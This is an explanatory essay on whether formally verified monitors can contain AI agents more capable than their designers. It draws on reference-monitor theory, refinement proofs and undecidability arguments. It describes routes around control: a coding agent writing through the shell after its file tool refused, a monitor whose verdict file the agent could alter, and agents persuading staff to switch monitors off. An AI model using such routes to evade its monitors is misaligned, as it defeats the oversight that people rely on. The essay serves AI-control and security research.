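# Whether a formally verified monitor can contain an agent more capable than its designers

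## What is a formally verified monitor, and what would it have to contain?

A formally verified monitor is a program that stands between an AI agent and everything the agent can affect. The agent is typically a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run programs or send messages. The monitor checks each action the agent requests against a fixed set of rules, called the *policy*, and blocks whatever the policy forbids. "Formally verified" means that a computer has checked a mathematical proof that the monitor does this correctly for every possible request.

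Such a monitor is attractive because it might let people use an agent whose intentions they cannot establish and whose abilities exceed their own. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated but unverified test environment in July 2026. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what mattered most for securing AI, and formal verification of security properties came ninth on the resulting list of ten.

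### An example

Suppose a company sets an agent to work on a research problem under this policy. The agent may read files in one folder. It may call three tools: a calculator, a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) and a tool that sends written reports to staff. It may take at most 1,000 steps. The policy forbids everything else.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes how such a monitor works. When the agent proposes a tool call, the monitor holds it, works out what state the system would be in after the call, and checks that state against the policy. If the policy allows it, the call runs and the monitor records the new state. Otherwise the monitor discards the call and returns an error to the agent. In the example, the state can be little more than the number *n* of steps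 taken so far. The monitor allows a request if *n* is below 1,000 and the request is either to read a file in the folder or to call one of the three tools.

Even a policy this short must specify whether refused requests count toward the allowance. In the cycle that Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe, a refused call leaves the state unchanged, so refusals would not use up the allowance and the agent could keep testing the monitor indefinitely. A designer who wants to limit the agent to 1,000 attempts in total has to count refused requests too, as the example does.

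The tools also differ in how much they let the agent do. A calculator takes and returns numbers. A compiler opens files itself, so if it has access to more than the one folder, the agent may learn through it what the monitor would not let the agent read directly. The report tool sends free text to people.

### Anderson's three requirements

The idea of such a monitor is half a century older than AI agents. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what a panel of experts thought this would take. The panel worried most about the "malicious user", someone with legitimate access to the machine who can write and run arbitrary programs on it. An AI agent with a compiler comes close to that description.

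James Anderson proposed the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. He set three requirements for it.

- It must always be invoked. If there is any route to a resource that skips the check, the check protects nothing. In the example, a monitor that inspects the agent's own file requests but ignores the files the compiler opens has a folder rule in name only. Security engineers now call this requirement *complete mediation*. Anderson drew a further consequence from it: if designers suspend the checks for some program, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the requirements too.
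- It must be tamperproof. An agent that can edit the list of permitted tools, or set the step counter back to zero, faces a monitor that works perfectly and enforces rules of the agent's choosing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse completely. Without this, nobody can know whether the monitor checks correctly in all cases, or even whether it always runs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, treated "small enough" as equivalent to being capable of a proof of correctness, so proof was part of the concept from the beginning.

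A commercial system of the time, the Honeywell HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, met none of the three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, which was a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not always apply. If the operating system itself were counted as the monitor, the monitor would have between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Anderson thought the number of successful break-ins was enough to show that the system was not tamperproof.

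The panel also explained why testing could not show that a system was secure. Organisations hired "tiger teams" to attack their systems, and no known team had yet failed to get in. Anderson concluded that even if a team did fail, the system's security would be unknown, since another team might have succeeded.

Anderson acknowledged that the three requirements assume that the system correctly identifies its users, that someone protects the building and the communication lines, and that the hardware works. He wrote that experience had shown hardware faults to have little effect on security, apart from a few isolated incidents. That was reasonable for random faults, but it is less reassuring when an adversary can look for faults and try to exploit them.

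### How present-day agents measure up

In October 2026 Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, applied Anderson's criteria to the defences around current AI agents. They started from 116 mechanisms in standard textbooks on operating systems and looked for the counterpart of each in deployed agents. They judged that 11 had carried over with essentially the same meaning and that 65 were missing, most of them protections. These totals are softer than they look, because 84 of the verdicts rest on reading documentation and reasoning about designs. Their grades for particular kinds of defence bear more directly on containment:

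| Defence | Always invoked | Tamperproof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules written into the model's instructions | no | no | no |
| Training the model to rank some instructions above others | partly | no | no |
| Hooks that intercept tool calls | yes | yes | partly |
| Formal policy enforcement outside the model | yes | yes | yes |
| Sandbox on the host computer | yes | yes | yes |

A rule in the model's instructions fails on every count, largely regardless of its wording. The model may not follow it. The rule arrives in the same stream of text as the documents and web pages it is meant to guard against, so hostile text can override it. Its effect also depends on a neural network that nobody can check in advance. Telling the agent in the example to stay in its folder therefore doesn't guarantee that it will, and a separate program has to enforce the rule.

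Two of the experiments show that moving the check outside the model is not enough either. Li and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the permitted workspace, but the same write succeeded through the shell, a general-purpose command line the agent could also use. In all five runs with a real model in control, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The designers had put the check in the file tool but not in the shell, which is an example of Anderson's first failure.

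In the other experiment, Li and colleagues fed broken or missing replies to two monitors that are themselves language models. Both blocked the action in all ten cases, as a monitor should when it fails. But both also read text that the agent had written, and one stored its verdict in a file that the agent could alter. The researchers did not try to talk either monitor into approving something harmful, so they found a weakness in the design but did not demonstrate a break-in.

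I would not put much weight on the full marks for host sandboxes, which use the features of an ordinary operating system to confine a program.

  

They show that a sandbox can in principle meet the criteria, but *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) points out that production sandboxes are audited but not formally verified. Its example is Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and gave ordinary programs privileges they should not have had.

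### What a proof is a proof of

Proving a monitor correct requires a *specification*, an exact mathematical description of what the monitor must do. In the example, the specification would define, for every value of *n* and every request, whether the monitor lets the request through and what *n* becomes. *Formal verification* means proving that the monitor's code meets the specification for every possible input, with a program called a *proof checker* confirming each step. Testing covers only a sample of inputs, so it can reveal bugs but cannot rule them out. A proof can rule them out, as the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* emphasises, but only if "bug" means a departure from the specification.

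The policy is what the company wants, namely that the agent should read only the project's files. The specification is a mathematical statement of that policy, and it may fail to capture it. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) divided the work into four stages: find out what security a community needs, express those needs as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model satisfies the requirement. They noted that only the last stage is purely mathematical. A proof can therefore be flawless even if someone made a mistake at an earlier stage.

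The *trusted computing base* is everything that has to work correctly for the guarantee to hold, including hardware, software and human procedures. It is usually much larger than the monitor. Heiser (2025), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, puts the core of Linux at around 20 million lines of code, with probably tens of thousands of bugs, against about ten thousand lines for seL4, a formally verified alternative. A perfect 500-line monitor running on Linux depends on those 20 million lines as well. The guarantee also depends on the processor and the proof checker working correctly.

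Policies of this kind protect integrity and confidentiality. *Integrity* means that the agent cannot change what it should not, such as files outside the folder or the monitor's own step counter. *Confidentiality* means that the agent cannot learn or pass on what it should not. An agent that reads payroll records it should not see, but cannot alter them, has broken confidentiality but not integrity.

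Goguen and Meseguer defined a precise property, *noninterference*, that covers both. One part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does affects what the second can observe. This means that deleting the first part's commands from any history of commands would leave the outputs the second part sees unchanged. The payroll system's integrity is safe from the agent if the agent does not interfere with it, and the agent learns nothing about salaries if the payroll system does not interfere with the agent. Noninterference cannot hold everywhere, however. The agent in the example exists to send reports to staff, so its actions must affect what they see. The policy has to allow that channel and limit it.

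### The agent remains unverified

The proof is only about the monitor, which is a short, ordinary program. It establishes that the monitor lets through only what the policy permits, whatever the agent requests. No one knows how to prove that the agent will never attempt anything harmful, which would be a claim about the learned behaviour of a neural network.

Moon and Varshney make the separation explicit by modeling the AI as a procedure with no body, which may return any action that fits the required format. They prove that the surrounding software follows the policy whichever action the AI returns. Their trusted base includes the policy, the verification tools, a small piece of connecting code and the assumption that every real effect passes through the interface they checked, but not the AI model, its training or its instructions.

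*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) takes the same approach and illustrates it with a travel agency's agent. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the contract requires a recorded quality rating and this hotel has none, so the checking program refuses the booking. The program has not detected the conflict of interest and does not need to, because the booking breaks the contract whatever the motive.

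A monitor that ignores motives leaves the agent free to do anything the policy permits. An agent allowed to send reports can send misleading ones. Moon and Varshney therefore say their method cannot guarantee that an agent will be truthful or refrain from deception.

### What "more capable than its designers" means

For containment, an agent more capable than its designers is one that may find any attack that exists. It may notice a gap in the specification that every reviewer missed, or a processor flaw that the manufacturer does not know about. Designers therefore cannot rely on an attack being too obscure to discover.

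The agent still cannot do what is logically or physically impossible. If the monitor handles every possible request correctly, the agent cannot find one that it handles wrongly. The agent also cannot send a signal where no physical path exists. Many familiar protections are weaker. For example, a code may be secure only because nobody knows how to solve the underlying mathematical problem quickly, and a more capable agent might find a way.

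The usual threat model for a reference monitor, which Solko-Breslin and colleagues adopt, assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the policy and the tools but cannot bypass the monitor, disable it or modify the policy. Against an agent more capable than they are, the designers have to make each of those limits hold. In the example, they would need to establish that the compiler opens no file outside the folder, that nothing the agent can do alters the step counter, and that the agent cannot get any staff member who reads its reports to switch the monitor off.

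## Why would a proof hold however capable the agent is?

A proof that covers every possible request also covers the requests a superhuman attacker would choose. Suppose the monitor accepts any string of up to a million characters as a request. The set of such strings is enormous, but it does not grow as the agent becomes more capable. A more capable agent can only get better at searching that set for a string the monitor mishandles, and if the monitor handles every string correctly, no such string exists.

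The proof also holds against an agent that plans ahead. Even if the agent sends thousands of requests and adapts to each refusal, the monitor still receives a sequence of requests, and a proof about all sequences covers it. The same is true of an agent that chooses at random, or of several agents working together, provided the monitor handles their requests one at a time.

Most evidence about AI safety is weaker than a proof. Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the attacks they cover. An empirical guarantee covers attacks someone has tried, a distributional one covers attacks drawn from a stated range of inputs, and a universal one covers everything the agent could request. The agent's capability matters a great deal for the two weaker kinds. If a filter stops 99.9% of the attacks its developers try, an agent that works out what the remaining 0.1% have in common can limit itself to attacks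 of that kind.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base a programme for AI safety on the argument that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They add that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. Their example is a proof checker for the formal language Metamath, which is 300 lines of Python and whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. People could therefore let an AI they do not trust write both a program and the proof that the program is safe, and trust only the checker.

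The proposal covers much more than a monitor. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted *proof-carrying code*, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and hardware that runs nothing else. In one of their scenarios, a terrorist group tries to use AI to design and release a virus. The design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each operate only if given a proof of safety. Humans, with AI help, would still decide what the specifications require. Most of the deployed programs would not be neural networks, which the two thought were too messy to verify easily.

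A monitor like the one in the running example requires much less proof, since the agent stays a neural network and nobody has to prove anything about it. The specification is also far easier to write. "Reads only files in this folder" is a short formal statement, whereas nobody has a formal definition of a DNA sequence that is safe for humans. The argument from "every possible request" is equally valid in both cases, but it is much less clear what one would be proving in the DNA case.

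In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) argued that guardrails that merely try to prevent harm are inadequate against a superintelligent adversary, and that the harm has to be impossible. He also presented a small demonstration in which he and a colleague trained a neural network to add binary numbers and extracted the method it had learned as Python code. They then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data.

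Tegmark's later talk with the same title, *Provably Safe AI* (2025), proposed using powerful networks mainly to write such code instead of deploying them. In this process, which Tegmark calls "vericoding", a human writes the specification, an AI writes the program and the proof, and a small checker confirms the result. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), off-the-shelf language models attempted 12,504 specifications and succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% of those in a verified form of Rust and 27% of those in Lean. These figures measure the effort vericoding takes more than its safety, because the checker rejects failed attempts and someone has to try again.

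Tegmark also conjectured that more intelligent networks will be able to convert a larger share of what they have learned into verified code. Binary addition is weak evidence for this. The case for a verified monitor doesn't depend on this conjecture, because the monitor's code is short and people already know how to write it.

### Proving the policy of the running example

The example's policy is simple enough to prove by hand. Call a request *permitted* if it reads a file in the project folder or calls one of the three tools. The monitor keeps a count *n* of the requests the agent has made, and for the purposes of the proof we also keep a list *H* of the requests that have run. At the start *n* is 0 and *H* is empty. When a request *r* arrives, the monitor follows these rules:

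- If *n* is below 1,000 and *r* is permitted, it runs *r*, which goes onto the list *H*, and adds one to *n*.
- If *n* is below 1,000 and *r* is not permitted, it refuses *r* and adds one to *n*.
- If *n* is 1,000, it refuses *r* and changes nothing.

The claim is that, at every moment, every request in *H* is permitted and the length of *H* is at most *n*, which is at most 1,000.

The proof is by induction. It shows that the claim holds at the start and that no single request can make it false. At the start *H* is empty and *n* is 0, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds at some later moment and the agent makes a request *r*, which can be anything.

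If *n* is below 1,000 and *r* is permitted, *H* gains one permitted request and *n* goes up by one. Every entry in *H* is still permitted, the length of *H* is still at most *n*, and *n* is still at most 1,000. If *n* is below 1,000 and *r* is not permitted, *H* stays the same and *n* goes up by one, so the claim still holds. If *n* is 1,000, nothing changes. These cases cover every request, so the claim always holds.

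No step of the proof depends on how the agent chose *r*. The same proof applies whether the requests come from a random number generator or from an agent that has studied the monitor's code for a thousand years.

The proof is about the three rules, though, and a computer runs code. Someone still has to show that the code follows the rules.

### The containment verification theorem

Moon and Varshney's theorem closes that gap for any monitor of this general kind. They describe a monitor as a *labelled transition system*, which has five parts:

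- a set *S* of states the system can be in;
- a set *A* of actions the agent can return;
- a set *E* of boundary events, meaning effects on the outside world, with a "no effect" event for refused actions;
- a starting state *s*₀;
- a transition relation, which lists, for each state *s* and action *a*, the events *e* that may follow and the states *s*′ the system may end up in.

The model must specify at least one outcome for every action in every state, so the agent cannot find an action that has no specified outcome. A *trace* is a complete history that begins at *s*₀ and follows the transition relation at each step.

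The agent is an *oracle*, which here means any function that takes the history so far and returns an action in *A*. This definition also covers an agent that acts at random, if we fix the outcomes of its random choices in advance. The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on each step, such as "if *e* reads a file, the file is in the folder".

There are two such systems. The abstract model *M* is a clean mathematical description, like the three rules above. The implementation model *I* describes what the program does in more detail. Both take the same actions, and each has its own version of the policy, Π_M and Π_I. The implementation *refines* the abstract model if there is a way of matching up their states and events that meets three conditions:

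- Their starting states match.
- Whenever their states match and the implementation takes a step on some action, the abstract model can take a step on the same action, with a matching event, into a matching state.
- Whenever two steps match in this way and the abstract step satisfies Π_M, the implementation's step satisfies Π_I.

The theorem is that if the abstract model satisfies Π_M for every possible sequence of actions, and the implementation refines that model, then the implementation satisfies Π_I at every step for any oracle.

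The proof starts with any oracle and any trace it produces against the implementation. The starting states match. If the states match before a step, the refinement condition on steps guarantees an abstract step with the same action, after which the states match again. By induction, the whole trace has an abstract counterpart containing exactly the agent's actions. The abstract model satisfies its policy for all sequences of actions, including this one. By the condition on policies, the same holds for each step of the implementation.

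Refinement can catch programming mistakes that testing misses. Suppose a programmer stores the running example's counter in a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 gives 0, so the counter never reaches 1,000 and the limit never takes effect. A test that stopped after 200 requests would not reveal the mistake. But the 256th request takes *n* from 255 to 256 in the abstract model, while it takes the byte from 255 to 0 in the implementation. The states no longer match, so no valid refinement proof exists.

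The theorem is simple, and its proof takes a paragraph. The hard part is establishing its two conditions for a particular program. The result then applies to the deployed system only if every real effect the agent can have corresponds to some event in *E*. The trusted base also includes the choice of how to match abstract states and events with concrete ones, because a proof can succeed under a bad choice without establishing much.

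### The PocketFlow trial

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a 
framework of about 100 lines of code for building AI agents. The agent could return four kinds of action, and the policy had the same form as the one in the running example.

Claude models wrote the specification, the formal models and the proofs, and Dafny checked them. An AI that can see a program may write a useless "specification" that just redescribes whatever the program does. To prevent this, the pipeline normally hid the code from the model that was deriving the safety property. Before the final check, the researchers also ran Dafny on a version of the proof with its contents removed and a version with a planted error, and required both to fail.

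The trial's four runs covered two workflows, one for an agent that reads files and one for an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the workflow. In one mode, however, a rule about tools passed only because it applied to an empty list. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers then compiled the verified code into Python and sent it a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only the permitted ones.

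This is good evidence that the method works on a small program, and that AI can now do much of the labour. It is weaker evidence about the agents companies deploy, whose interfaces may have dozens of actions. Moon and Varshney point out that if a framework exposes a general-purpose shell, its guarantee is only as strong as the restrictions on that shell. The same is true of the compiler in the running example.

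The model also differs from the running program. Moon and Varshney proved their result about a state machine that leaves out timing, hardware behaviour and concurrency. No proof connects the running Python code to the state machine in those respects.

### What the proof assumes

The argument for a verified monitor is therefore conditional. If all of the following hold, the agent cannot break the policy:

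- Every effect the agent can have passes through the monitor. This is complete mediation.
- The specification correctly captures the policy people wanted.
- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and the compiler preserves what they establish.
- The hardware behaves as the proof's model of it describes, whatever the agent does.
- The people in charge do not switch the monitor off, weaken its policy or grant exceptions that defeat its purpose.

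Moon and Varshney state most of these themselves. Apart from failed proofs, which Dafny detects, they expect failures to come from real effects that bypass the modelled events and from policies that don't capture what their authors intended. They exclude hardware faults from the theorem, and their trusted base doesn't include the people who could override the monitor.

Omohundro did include people in later comments online. He argued that safe infrastructure needs software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, hardware that does not leak signals and social mechanisms that resist manipulation. His goal was that "adversaries in a specified class" provably cannot break specified safety criteria. That is a more careful claim than the one about what no superintelligence can do, because it makes clear that someone has to specify the class.

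*BP* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) examines how much a security proof establishes. A proof is a deduction about a formal model, whereas the claim that a deployed system is secure is about the world, and only observation can support it. If someone breaks into a verified system, the proof is still valid, but the model did not match the system.

"Secure" can mean that a system withstands the attacks people actually make on it over some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks open to an adversary with stated powers. Security proofs establish the last of these, but non-experts tend to think they cover all possible attacks. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4, the verified operating-system core, alongside words such as "unhackable" and "bug free". Even Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week's work to understand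 seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it.

Containment therefore depends heavily on which powers the proof assumes the agent has. Moon and Varshney's oracle can choose any action but has no other powers. It cannot measure how long the monitor takes to reply, disturb the memory chips or win an engineer's trust. Murray and van Oorschot warn of a moral hazard, because a researcher who is stuck on a proof can often complete it by assuming a weaker attacker.

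Besides assumptions about the attacker, a proof may rest on assumptions about how operators set up the system and about the world. Operators can enforce the assumptions about setup. For instance, the proofs that seL4 keeps information in separate compartments require its normal mechanism for delivering signals from devices to be switched off. Operators can investigate assumptions about the world, such as that hardware meets its specification, but cannot make them true by changing a setting.

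The proof is still useful because it moves the doubt from the monitor's code to a list of assumptions, where people can then concentrate their effort. Gerwin Klein made a similar point about seL4 in 2009, writing that its proof took 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation".

### A bound on the chance of a breach

The list also gives a limit on how likely a breach is. Write *F*₁ to *F*₅ for the events that each of the five premises fails. If none of them fails, the theorem rules out a breach. So a breach requires at least one failure, and

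P(breach) ≤ P(*F*₁ or *F*₂ or … or *F*₅) ≤ P(*F*₁) + P(*F*₂) + … + P(*F*₅).

The last step holds because adding the probabilities counts any overlap more than once, which can only make the total larger. The failures do not need to be independent, which is useful because a rushed company may well make mistakes in both its specification and its hardware.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of failure is 5% for mediation, 4% for the specification, 0.1% for the checker and compiler, 2% for the hardware and 10% for the people. The bound is the sum of these, 21.1%. The actual chance of at least one failure would be about 19.6% if the failures were independent, and 10% if they overlapped as much as possible. A perfect checker and compiler would lower the bound only to 21%. With numbers like these, further work on the checker would be a poor use of effort while the staff remain easy to fool.

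A premise of the proof can fail without causing a breach, because the attacker may never notice. Ordinary attackers miss many flaws for years. The bound on risk treats every failed premise as a breach, so greater skill at finding flaws cannot push the risk above the bound.

A more capable agent can still make some of the proof's assumptions more likely to fail. Whether a network cable bypasses the monitor is settled before anyone turns the agent on, but whether an engineer grants a dangerous exception may depend on how persuasive the agent's reports are. Hardware failures may also depend on the agent's skill if it can run programs that cause faults. An estimate of these risks based on experience with human attackers would probably be too low.

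Murray and van Oorschot are sceptical of putting probabilities on such assumptions because there is little data to check them against. They seem right about the individual figures, but the inequality is still useful for showing which premises matter most and that a flawless proof cannot make up for a weak premise.

### Guarantees that depend on the agent's ability

Cryptography adds a different kind of premise. Suppose the monitor accepts an update to its policy only if the update carries the security officer's *digital signature*, a string of characters that anyone can check but that, supposedly, only the holder of a secret key can produce.

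A proof can establish that the monitor rejects every update whose signature fails the check. The same method cannot establish that the monitor rejects every update from the agent, because it treats the agent as an oracle that may return any string, including a valid signature. To rule this out, the designers have to make an assumption about the agent's ability, namely that finding a valid signature would take more computation than it can do. Cryptographers believe forgery is this hard for particular signature schemes mainly because many people have tried to break them and failed, not because anyone has proved it.

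Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal also relies on cryptography, since its secure devices would check signatures, among other things, before acting. The claim that no intelligence can do the provably impossible does not protect the parts of the design that depend on cryptography.

AI has already changed which attacks are feasible. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The model took about 60 hours. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸ (The Hacker News, 2026), a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, and no system in production was affected. HAWK's designers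 withdrew it from the US standards process (Wetmore, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, 2026).

The results of November 2026 concerned schemes that people already use, which rest on problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm for some problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure, the kind used in the US signature standard ML-DSA. The algorithm's running time grows much more slowly with one measure of the problem's size than cryptographers had thought possible.

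The new attack on lattice cryptography does not break the ML-DSA standard. CIRG, an independent group of cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that attacking even the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks would take fewer, but are still infeasible. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the speed-up appears only at enormous sizes, while the standards use small, fixed ones. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but it is unclear whether any improvement will reach the sizes in use.

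The research left Anthropic with less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones, The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported. Then on December 2, three US agencies acknowledged that recent discoveries by AI companies bear on the security of cryptography in use today, though they saw no immediate or widespread threat, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

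So a monitor that depends on signatures needs another term in the sum, for the chance that the agent can forge one. That chance rises as agents improve, and it has to stay low for as long as the monitor is in service. Many computers check a signature on their basic software when they start, so even a monitor that never handles signatures may depend on one. The US National Security Agency, in a statement covered by The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), warned that the algorithms behind these signatures may be hard to replace during a device's lifetime.

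Designers can avoid some of this by putting the monitor and its policy in memory that nobody can rewrite. The agent then can't change them with a forged update, but the company also can't correct the policy without replacing the hardware.

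## Which rules can a monitor enforce, and does undecidability rule containment out?

A monitor can enforce a rule if it can work out, before each action, whether that action would break the rule. It can do this for "Read only files in this folder" but not for "Never cause harm." Some authors have used a 1930s result about predicting what a program will do to argue that nobody can contain a very capable AI. The result is correct, but a monitor can often enforce a rule without making such a prediction.

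### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to decide, given any program and its input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. Running the program settles the question if it finishes, but a program that is still running after a year may or may not finish later.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts on that input. Suppose such a program, *D*, existed. We could then write another program, *G*, which takes a program's code as input and uses *D* to check whether that program halts when given its own code. If *D* outputs yes, *G* loops forever, and if *D* outputs no, *G* halts. When *G* is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what *D* outputs. This makes *D* wrong about *G*, so *D* cannot exist.

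A problem is *undecidable* if no program can solve every case of it. Individual cases may still be easy. For example, a program that only prints one line clearly halts.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about a program's behaviour. If some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no program can decide for all of them which do. The theorem does not apply to a program's text or to what the program does within a fixed time. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives "terminates within 100 steps" as an example of a property a checker can always decide, because it can try every input the program could read in 100 steps.

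### The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied these results to AI. They split containment between two programs. Harm(*R*, *D*) decides whether a program *R*, given input *D*, will harm humans. Control(*R*, *D*) then disables *R* if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no. They argue that Harm cannot exist:

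1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. *T* runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone.
2. Write a program HaltHarm that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms humans exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
4. If Harm existed, applying it to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether *T* halts on *I*.
5. *T* and *I* could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

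Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program and has at least one harmful action open to it. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable". Iyad Rahwan, a co-author, said in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that this in effect makes a containment algorithm unusable.

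The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends on an unusual definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and *allows it to act otherwise*. By this definition, locking a machine in a sealed vault does not contain it if some of the actions the vault prevents would have been harmless. A monitor that blocked every harmful action would also fail if it ever blocked a harmless one.

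Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate solutions are possible, with an error rate that can be tiny but never zero. A checker can err by letting a harmful program run or by disabling a harmless one. The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and makes neither error, but not one that sometimes disables harmless programs and never lets a harmful one run.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates this asymmetry with a gatekeeper who must approve only programs that never open a particular safe. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until the safe opens, but no method can confirm every case of compliance. One example is a program that searches for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It passed every test of up to a million steps, but it is harmless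 if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when the paper appeared in November 2026.

Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that such difficulties are not typical and come mainly from programs designed to cause them. This finding gives little reassurance when a capable agent writes the programs, because the agent can design them to cause the same difficulties.

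### Jilk's argument about agents

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, had already reached a similar result for agents that interact with their surroundings. In Jilk's model, an agent alternates between acting and perceiving, and a standard of behaviour is a set of acceptable histories of actions and perceptions. Jilk requires that some histories be unacceptable and that an agent which has behaved acceptably so far always have an acceptable action available. Some agents always choose such an action and others do not, and by Rice's theorem no program can decide for every agent which kind it is.

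So no automated test can certify every agent before it runs. People could still prove that a particular agent meets the standard, and the proof is easy for an agent that never does anything. But Jilk expected the proof to be arduous for a general AI, especially one that learns, and developers would have to repeat it whenever they changed the agent's code.

Jilk's paper also describes a way around its impossibility proof, using a monitor that Jilk called a "deontological governor". The governor receives the history so far and the agent's proposed action, and passes the action on only if it meets the standard. Jilk thought the governor should be relatively straightforward to build if the standard is computable, and perhaps as straightforward to verify. It would not need to change when the agent learned something or when developers rewrote the agent.

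### CSER's reply

The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) thought that press coverage had overstated what Alfonseca and colleagues proved. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) makes two main points. First, Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Second, engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, in which case the assumption linking the theorem to superintelligence would be false.

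The first point is right, and it shows that undecidability does not prevent proving a *monitor* correct. It helps less with the agent, because nobody knows how to construct such a proof for a neural network, and CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

The second point doesn't fit current agents well. Coding agents write programs and run them, and an agent that can run whatever it writes can run HaltHarm. A company could forbid its agents from running whatever they write, but they would lose much of their value, and the company may not need to predict what they do.

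### Waiting instead of predicting

Suppose the company in the running example wants to know, before it switches the agent on, whether the agent will ever request a file outside the project folder. No program can answer this for every possible agent. One possible agent runs some program *T* and makes a forbidden request for the payroll file if and only if *T* halts. The limit of 1,000 requests does not help, because the agent can compute for any length of time between requests.

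The monitor does not need to determine whether *T* finishes. The agent requests the payroll file only if *T* finishes, and the monitor then compares the file's location with the project folder and refuses the request. The file stays unread either way. This does not solve the halting problem, because if *T* runs forever, the monitor never determines that it does. Hamlen and colleagues point out that monitors enforce "undecidable" policies this way, by waiting until a forbidden event is about to occur.

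This works because checking a single request is a short calculation that always finishes. Some rules can't be checked this way. Suppose the company also lets the agent submit programs to run on a second computer, on condition that they never delete anything there. If nothing checks the programs while they run, the monitor has to determine from their code whether they will ever delete anything, and no method can do that correctly for every program.

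The monitor can still avoid every dangerous mistake by refusing any program it is unsure about. For example, it could accept only programs written in a restricted language with no way to delete anything, or only programs that come with a proof of compliance. The company could also put another monitor on the second computer to check each deletion as it comes up, which again makes prediction unnecessary.

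Refusing when unsure means refusing some harmless programs, and Pérez-Acle proves that better rules cannot prevent this. Any rulebook *n* bits long that admits no forbidden program also excludes some acceptable program of roughly *n* bits. But a company only needs a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list can include or omit any other program.

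If programs may run for at most a billion steps, a checker can decide any question about their behaviour by running them to the limit. However, Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must use nearly the whole limit on some programs, so checking a program can take about as long as running it.

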